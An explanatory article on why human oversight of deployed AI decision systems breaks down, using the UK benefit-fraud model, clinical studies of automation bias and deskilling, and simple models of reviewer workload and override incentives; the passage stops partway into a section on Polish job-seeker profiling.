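# Breakdown of human oversight in deployed AI decision systems: causes, detection and response

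## What human oversight of an AI decision system is, and when it has broken down

Human oversight of an AI decision system is the assigned work of monitoring it during use and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. Benefit agencies, insurers, hospitals, lenders and employers let AI systems recommend or make decisions about people. Many keep a person in the process who can overrule the system, and they count on that person to catch its errors.

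An *oversight breakdown* is a state in which the people assigned to oversee a system no longer reduce its harms as much as its deployment relies on them to. They may still be going through files, and the AI may be as accurate as before.

### One benefit claim, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024 to 2025, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Some requests are fraudulent. Since about 2022, DWP has used a machine-learning model trained on past fraud, according to the legal magazine *Counsel*. The model gives each new request a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review.

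A hypothetical claimant, a cleaner, has lost her job and just moved house. Her request is honest, but the data on her form include a new address and a newly opened bank account, which push her score over the threshold. The resulting flag amounts to a recommendation that a DWP employee review her request before paying. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) describes some precautions at this stage: the referral carries no risk rating, the employee is not told that a model produced it, and control cases are mixed in with the high-risk ones. A referral alone therefore does not prove that anything is wrong with the request. The employee reviews the file and decides whether to pay or decline.

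If the answer is no, the cleaner can ask again, and her entitlement to Universal Credit is a separate decision. When the department automates a decision, it tells the claimant and explains how to ask for a human review, according to a minister's answer of February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). For many benefit decisions, the last step is a formal appeal, where someone who took no part in the decision looks at it afresh.

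The cleaner is the *affected person*, and the employee is the *reviewer*, someone who checks individual AI recommendations, decisions or proposed actions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses two terms from the European Union's AI Act for the organisations involved. The *provider* builds or commissions an AI system and then sells it or brings it into use. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, as DWP does here. An organisation that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer, while one that buys a tool may be unable to inspect or retrain it.

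DWP calls the human intervention its "ultimate safeguard". Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 requests over three years after the model had marked them as high-risk. In October 2026 Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), stated that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that a month later the department was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with the assurance that staff would make all the decisions. Both assurances concern where a person is involved in the process, not what their involvement achieves.

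### Approval, supervision and review in aggregate

People can oversee an AI decision system by approving each decision, by supervising the system as it runs and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by setting its objectives and reviewing its overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels for these roles: in the loop, on the loop and over the loop.

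Baum and Laux offer a better test than the prepositions do, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the decision waits, the person is a "gate". If it goes ahead, the person is a "switch". The employee with the cleaner's file is a gate, so if the office closes for a week, flagged requests pile up and somebody notices. If DWP had let the model decline high-risk requests unless an employee objected within a day, the employee would be a switch, and the same closure would produce a week of unchecked refusals, with no queue for anyone to notice.

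The test works equally well for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software or making purchases. An agent has a gate if it stops and asks before making a payment, and a switch if it announces the payment and proceeds after thirty seconds. In both cases, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the user's two jobs are to prevent unintended harm, a role that comes from aviation, and to authorise consequential actions, a role that comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

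Review in aggregate usually comes after decisions have taken effect, so it can't help the cleaner, though it may protect the next person in her position. A delay before review doesn't matter if staff can still stop the decisions. Baum and Laux count it as live supervision when staff check a day's decisions in one batch before releasing them.

DWP also reviews its model in aggregate. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control sample. But staff decide the cases in both groups, so if they decide badly, that figure is unreliable. Hiding the model's role from staff at least keeps them from favouring the cases it picks.

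Baum and Laux go further and argue that approving every case does not by itself count as oversight. On their account, an overseer stands outside the routine decision process, ready and able to step in, while an approver is part of that process. This is stricter than everyday usage, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the analogy of an inspector at the end of a production line, whom managers can treat either as a check on the line or as part of it. In practice, if DWP treats its employee as part of the decision process, somebody else has to oversee the employee and the model together.

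### The layers and aims of oversight

The fullest recent framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the role and trained people for it. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

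Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, people review single outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. In *systemic oversight*, they review many cases together and can retrain the AI or redesign the task around it. In *compliance oversight*, they enforce legal and contractual obligations.

Their example of a hiring tool that scores recorded interviews shows why one layer of oversight is not enough. Poor audio causes errors in the transcript, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who notices can ignore the score for that applicant. But a technician has to compare scores across groups to see that the problem recurs, and a compliance officer is needed to judge whether it amounts to unfair treatment and to stop the tool. Similarly,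 in the cleaner's case, if the model flags too many people who have just moved house, the employee with her file sees only one honest claimant and cannot detect the pattern.

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a welfare claim in which income records conflict with the declared income. The system should alert a human operator and, where necessary, transfer control. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case on.

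*Error detection*, which the cleaner needs, is more demanding because a person has to notice that the AI's confident answer is wrong.

*Synergy* means that people and AI together do better than either would alone, because people override the AI's wrong outputs and accept its right ones. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and in cases where the AI outperformed the humans. A deployer that promises synergy is therefore promising more than the average experiment achieved, and it would be unreasonable to call every review process that falls short of synergy broken.

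### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions a person must meet for oversight to work: the power to intervene (causal power), access to the relevant information (epistemic access), freedom to act (self-control) and the will to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The cleaner's request is an example of what happens when one of these is missing.

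Suppose the employee sees that she is honest and marks the file accordingly, but the mark has no effect on the payment system. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options"; another example is a stop button that does not work. Suppose instead that the payment system works, but the tenancy agreement that explains her new address is in a database the employee cannot open. The employee sees an unexplained mismatch and declines.

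The employee might also have the agreement on the screen but be at the end of a double shift and read it without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues define freedom to act as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or monotony can remove that freedom without anyone giving an order. Even a rested, informed and fully empowered employee might be convinced that most people who ask for advances are cheats. In every version of this example, the file shows a human decision and the cleaner gets no money.

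Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. For example, training does not help an employee whose override has no effect. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough because the requirements for a factory robot differ from those for a university admissions tool.

They also conclude that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An employee who lacked any of the three was therefore not responsible, in this sense, for refusing the cleaner, even if their name is on the file. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation makes scapegoats of people when it gives them responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

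### When oversight has broken down

The four conditions help to explain why oversight fails, but whether it has failed should be judged by its results. Whether a person reviews each case is poor evidence, since a well-run off switch or aggregate review can protect people without case-by-case approval, while a fully staffed approval step can fail to protect anyone.

Even visible effort by reviewers is weak evidence that oversight is working. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks did not reveal. In 65 of 71 such tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but they fixed the defect in only 28. Many had rerun an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to expose the fault. The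 tasks were short, the defects were planted, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate does not carry over to benefit offices. Still, reviewers there very likely also miss errors despite checking.

A little arithmetic makes the idea of lost effect precise. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override) and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that they override). If overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision, the share of wrong decisions after review is

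*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is *e*. Review reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes even when reviewers wrongly override only 1% of the AI's correct decisions. The formula treats all errors alike, but a real assessment should not, because refusing an honest claimant her rent money is worse than paying a small advance in error.

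The definition of breakdown also refers to what the deployment *relies on*. If DWP adopted its model on the understanding that staff would catch most wrongful flags, and they now catch one in twenty, oversight has broken down, even if those few catches still do some good. If the AI is so accurate that checking may not be worth the wages, the deployer should stop claiming that people are checking and justify the system without that claim.

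Model failure means that the AI performs badly, which can happen whether or not oversight is working. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 decisions and leaves out false overrides. The AI makes 100 errors when it performs well and 800 when it performs badly. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors when oversight works and 5% when it has broken down.

| | Oversight working | Oversight broken down |
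|---|---|---|
| **AI performing well** | 30 wrong decisions remain. Reviewers accept 99.3% of outputs. | 95 wrong decisions remain. Reviewers accept 99.95% of outputs. |
| **AI performing badly** | Model failure, largely contained: 240 wrong decisions remain. Reviewers accept 94.4% of outputs. | Model failure with nothing to contain it: 760 wrong decisions remain. Reviewers accept 99.6% of outputs. |

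A manager would have trouble telling the two columns apart in the top row. When the AI is nearly always right, agreeing with it is nearly always correct, so an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one produce almost the same record. The 65 extra people harmed are scattered among 10,000. A high agreement rate even looks like evidence that the model is working well. A long run of correct outputs also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking, so the AI's good performance can weaken the review while making the decline harder to see.

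The reviewers may not know that they are missing errors either. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had left a hidden defect in place rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. If the AI then gets worse, because of a software update or a change in who applies, overrides by effective reviewers jump from 70 to 560 and somebody asks why. Overrides by failing reviewers rise only from 5 to 40, which is easy to miss among 10,000 decisions, and those reviewers approve 760 wrong decisions.

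## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A reviewer can know the job, be in no hurry and still approve a wrong recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, measured how often this happens as an AI deteriorates. They had 48 physicians classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI that got steadily worse. ("Physicians" is slightly generous, since 18 of them were medical students in their final year.)

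The researchers first told participants that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests, but they had actually set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time across four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as another clue that something was badly wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. By then the AI was always wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right exactly when they overrode it. They therefore caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

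Only six of the 48 physicians said afterwards that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The physicians had rated their trust in the AI after every fifth recording, so they had probably been thinking about its reliability. Most overrode individual answers without concluding that the system had broken.

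Half of the physicians had to give their own classification before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. This made no difference overall, although the researchers had expected it to help. In the last block, these physicians did worse than those who saw the recommendation first (52% against 65%). Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so they were reaching right answers and then abandoning some of them. Their confidence in those initial answers also dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians responded to disagreement with the AI by doubting themselves.

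Several different processes can end in the same missed error, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Automation bias

Automation bias starts with an AI that is usually right. The reviewer learns that checking rarely changes the decision and starts relying on the recommendation instead. They open fewer documents, or spend less time on each, and so miss the one that contradicts the AI. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated aids in the 1990s, described this as a "heuristic replacement" for careful information-seeking. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses where people direct their attention to explain both automation bias and complacency, in which people check a machine less because they trust it.

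Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation from the AI or to overlook something the AI failed to flag.

Wrong recommendations can mislead even very experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

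Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures mix the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals included a baseline without AI support. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

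What the AI fails to flag can be just as dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looked at those cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had not marked them. This is very direct evidence of automation bias, although the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

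Reviewers accept wrong recommendations partly because people who are unsure take advice, and an AI gives them a great deal of it. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that special deference to computers does not fully explain the problem.

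### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring can lead even a reviewer who reads every page to accept a wrong recommendation. The reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming a view and uses it as a starting point. The reviewer then looks for evidence that fits the answer, reads ambiguous evidence in its favour and adjusts too little away from it. By the end, the file seems to support the recommendation, so the reviewer approves it.

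In the cleaner's case, an employee who starts by suspecting fraud may see a new bank account as an attempt to hide something, while one who starts by thinking that she has just moved house may see it as part of the move. DWP's referrals carry no risk rating, so the employee has less to anchor on, although the referral itself is still a hint.

The heart-sound trial is evidence against anchoring as the main problem, at least for an isolated task and a failing system. Making reviewers judge first should largely prevent anchoring, but physicians who did so still abandoned correct opinions after seeing the AI's answer. Judging first therefore protects reviewers only if they are willing to keep their opinion when the AI disagrees.

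People can also anchor on their own first impressions. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. One explanation that Goh and colleagues offer, but did not test, is that physicians held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. Reviewers can thus reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, and telling them to be more sceptical would make them reject more of the good advice.

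### Falling vigilance

Reviewers' attention drifts when they spend most of their time waiting for something to correct. They glance at the screen less often, and when an error does come, they are not looking or they look without taking it in. Unlike automation bias, this can happen even when reviewers don't believe the AI is right.

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the active part of a job and leave a person to monitor the machine, a task people do badly. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

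A reviewer who acts as a switch, stepping in only when something looks wrong, is vulnerable to lapses of attention. One who acts as a gate is less vulnerable because every case requires a response, but that response can become automatic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects accounts from software developers who supervise coding agents. They describe approving prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, a decline known as approval fatigue, and one calls the arrangement "stultifying". These self-reports show that approval fatigue occurs, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss because of it.

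The heart-sound trial provides only limited evidence about vigilance because the task was short. Physicians listened to 40 recordings and could rest after 20. Their unaided answers also stayed accurate throughout, so they were evidently still listening.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Even fully attentive reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If nearly all of the AI's outputs are correct, one that looks odd is probably still correct. Reviewers learn this and demand stronger evidence before overriding the AI, so they accept wrong outputs that look only moderately suspicious.

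The effect follows from the arithmetic of evidence. Let *e* again be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Suppose the reviewer notices a clue that is *L* times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. The odds that this output is wrong are then

*L* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

If accepting a wrong output is as bad as overriding a correct one, the reviewer should override only when the output is more likely wrong than right. This requires *L* to exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *L* is how many times as likely the reviewer's clue is when the output is wrong as when it is correct. Any clue that favours error is enough when half of all outputs are wrong, but when 1% are wrong, *L* must exceed 99.

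The table applies this rule to an imaginary reviewer whose ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is the same in every row. The reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for both groups of outputs, and wrong outputs look more suspicious than right ones by two standard deviations on average.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
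| 30% | 72% | 8% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer is attentive and unbiased and makes as few mistakes as possible, yet catches one error in ten in the last row of the table. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch a large share of an accurate AI's errors may be expecting more than a sensible reviewer would deliver.

The threshold should change if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that letting a wrong refusal stand is ten times as bad as overturning a correct one. In 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, the same reviewer should then catch about 44 of the 100 errors instead of 10, but wrongly override 158 correct outputs (1.6%) instead of five. Reviewers can't work out from the files whether that trade-off is acceptable, so someone needs to tell them.

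Real people won't follow the rule exactly, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The heart-sound and mammography experiments cannot establish the size either, because errors were common in both.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also described a slower process. As the AI takes over routine work, reviewers get less practice and lose the skill they need to recognise its errors. Newcomers may never acquire that skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the irony that a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to intervene when necessary.

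The main field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with nearly 28 years' experience on average, performed both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

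The result is worrying, but lost skill may not explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up capacity, and the centres performed almost twice as many of the examinations under study in the second period. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Detection rates fell furthest at two centres where they had started high, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

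Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues think that exposure to AI made doctors worse at unaided examinations, and that earlier trials may have overstated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the detection rates with and without AI would also both have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

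Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. That would be a change of habit, which is presumably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A longer study points the other way. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, even in the rooms without AI, while weaker doctors stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers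 of the AI system.

Together, the two studies make it plausible that using AI erodes doctors' skills, but they do not establish it. They measured how well doctors work without AI, not whether doctors catch its errors. Their results matter most where the fallback process relies on the same doctors taking over.

### Whether explanations protect reviewers

One possible remedy is for the AI to give its reasons, so that reviewers can spot bad ones. The best recent evidence for this is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities with brief reasons, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. Radiologists who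 saw the step-by-step account were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare answer.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. When the diagnosis and the reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the bare answer. The explanation seems to have helped in other ways, such as making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), though the step-by-step version kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this. It had no significant effect when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or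 wrong in every format.

Radiologists did even worse with the ranked list, adopting its top answer 80% of the time when that answer and its explanation were wrong. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so these percentages rest on few cases. Still, they show that a list of diagnoses does not guarantee that doctors will consider several, as they are taught to do to keep an open mind.

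Other trials are more discouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. The clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% when the predictions came without explanations and 63.9% when they came with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model output improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but biased output removed much of the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

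Reviewers may accept a wrong recommendation partly because a fluent explanation makes it more persuasive, even if the explanation does not describe what the model did. Many tools produce explanations after the prediction by approximating the model's behavior. Sánchez notes that such explanations can change when the input changes slightly, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

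It is more useful to ask whether an explanation makes a recommendation easier to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a spot that the doctor can inspect at once, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes about as much work as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the observation in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. In the cleaner's file, "the address changed nine days ago and no tenancy agreement is attached" gives the employee facts to look up, whereas "the pattern resembles past fraud" only gives them a reason to agree.

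### How far the experiments carry over to real work

Much of the evidence on accepting wrong advice comes from experiments that differ from clinical practice in some respects. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would produce. In the heart-sound trial, the AI went from good to useless within 40 cases. No patient's health was at stake, and the physicians had no patient to examine. Sánchez rightly warns against using such figures to estimate the size of the effects in practice.

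Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in real work than in experiments. Frequent errors increase the number of wrong decisions, but they also give reviewers more reason to be suspicious. Given the arithmetic of rare errors, the catch rate would probably be lower where the AI is wrong once in 100 cases. A collapse from 90% to zero should also be easier to notice than a slow decline. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice than in their quiet room.

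A better objection is that these experiments concentrate on cases where AI does harm, and that it may do much more good in ordinary use. The largest field study supports this. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. Automation bias may well have affected the radiologists in MASAI, but screening with AI support still produced better results overall. This is reassuring only as long as the AI performs as it did in the trial.

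People who work with a system for months might learn weak spots that nobody could learn in an afternoon. Okumura and colleagues' good detectors, for example, kept improving. But the physicians in the heart-sound trial lowered their average trust only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

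Training does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. In another randomised trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received language-model advice on six cases. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect participants from the errors.

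Reviewers also can't adapt unless they find out that they were wrong. A DWP employee who declines an honest request may never hear what happened to the claimant, and can go on for years without a reason to trust the flag less.

There is little field data on whether working staff notice a bad system. The clearest example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Routine use had not revealed these failures because, as Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

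There is even less field evidence on public decisions. The EDPS cites England's Durham Constabulary, where officers frequently followed an algorithm's rating of how likely a suspect was to reoffend. Automation bias could explain this, but officers might also have followed the ratings because the ratings were good.

### When deferring to the AI is reasonable

Sometimes the AI's ratings are good, and accepting them is the right thing to do. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, physicians scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its ratings. The same is true of the physicians who scored 76% with GPT-4's help, when GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

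A simple calculation shows where the line falls. Take a yes-or-no question on which the AI is right with probability *a* and the reviewer, judging alone, with probability *h*. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Provided their errors are independent, the probability that it is the AI is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This exceeds one half whenever *a* is greater than *h*. A physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should defer to it, since the AI will be right in about six out of seven disagreements. Once the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, the physician will be right in nearly three out of four disagreements, and deferring becomes a mistake.

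On this view, it was reasonable for the physicians in the heart-sound trial to defer at first. The researchers had given them an impressive accuracy figure, and little in the first block contradicted it. Their mistake was to keep relying on the figure after it was no longer true. Deference is reasonable only while somebody keeps the figure up to date, and a reviewer working through one case at a time cannot easily do that. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases together, should share the job.

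The figure also has to apply to the case being reviewed. The average is 96%, but the rate may be much lower for people who have just moved house. The calculation holds only if the reviewer has no additional information. An employee who sees only the form the model scored has little basis for overruling an accurate model, but one who can see the cleaner's tenancy agreement has relevant information that the model lacked, and should pay her.

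## How workload, lack of authority and targets make review ineffective

An employee who can open the cleaner's tenancy agreement also needs time to read it, the power to act on it, and confidence that paying her will not get them into trouble. All of this depends on the employer, which can unintentionally make even a skilled and careful reviewer ineffective, and teaching the reviewer about automation bias will not fix that.

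### Too little time

Suppose ten reviewers, each working seven hours a day, share 12,000 recommendations a day. That leaves 21 seconds per case. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can properly review 700 cases a day, or 5.8% of the total. Reviewing every case properly would take 172 reviewers.

The same sum works for any office. If *R* reviewers work *H* hours a day, a proper review takes *m* minutes, and the AI produces *N* recommendations a day, the share of cases they can properly review is

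60*RH* / (*mN*)

Managers can do this calculation before they buy the system. They are most likely to get *m* wrong, because it depends on what the reviewer has to decide. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Timing experienced staff on cases they decide without the AI would give a reasonable estimate of *m*.

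Suppose ten reviewers oversee 12,000 AI recommendations a day. If they spend six minutes on each case they review, they can check 700 and must leave the rest. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, there are 120 errors a day, and 700 cases picked at random will contain about seven of them. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors they see will stop about five, and about 115 will get through. They would stop more by picking the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong, but somebody first has to find out which cases those are. If those 700 cases contained half of the errors, the reviewers would stop 42.

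If no decision can take effect until a reviewer approves it, 11,300 cases join the queue every day, and someone will soon tell the reviewers to speed up. At 21 seconds per case the queue disappears, but this removes the clearest sign that the office was short of staff, and every file now carries a reviewer's name.

An average of 21 seconds per case also limits how many recommendations a reviewer can override. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes 15 seconds, while overriding one takes six minutes because the reviewer has to open the documents and write down a reason. A reviewer with 1,200 cases a day then has time for 20 overrides, or 1.7% of cases, before falling behind. If the AI deteriorated until 10% of its recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who recognised all 120 errors at a glance would have time to correct only 20, and the agreement rate would stay above 98% however bad the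 AI became.

Time pressure can also make automation bias worse, according to work by the engineer Mary Cummings on decision aids in aviation, which the EDPS cites. A heavy workload can therefore make reviewers less likely to notice an error, as well as leaving them less time to correct it.

### Overrides that have no effect or cost too much

More time does not help reviewers who lack the power to change decisions. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

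A reviewer may also have an override that works and good personal reasons not to use it. The EDPS warns that people hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system's recommendation later turns out to be correct. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the cost to the reviewer of accepting a wrong recommendation, *B* the cost to them of overriding a correct one, and *k* the cost of any override, right or wrong, such as extra paperwork or a manager's attention. A reviewer who considered only their own interests would override when

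*p* > (*B* + *k*) / (*A* + *B*)

If a mistaken override and a mistaken acceptance bring the reviewer the same loss, and overriding has no other drawback, the reviewer should override when they are more than 50% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the loss from a mistaken override is three times as large as the loss from a mistaken acceptance, *A*, this threshold rises to 75%. If every override also brings a fixed loss, *k*, of 0.8 times *A*, the threshold rises to 95%. Once *k* exceeds *A*, the reviewer should never override, even when they are certain that the recommendation is wrong.

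This formula omits the harm to the cleaner. Most reviewers presumably care about that harm, which raises *A*, but their employer may do little to reinforce the concern. An override is visibly the reviewer's own decision from the start, whereas a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation can say that they followed the system, at least until the error becomes public and the organisation looks for someone to blame.

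### Poland's profiling of job seekers

Staff at Polish job centres are the best-documented example of reviewers who could override a system but rarely did. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. The system was a fixed formula, not a modern AI model, but the staff were in much the same position as any reviewer of automated recommendations.

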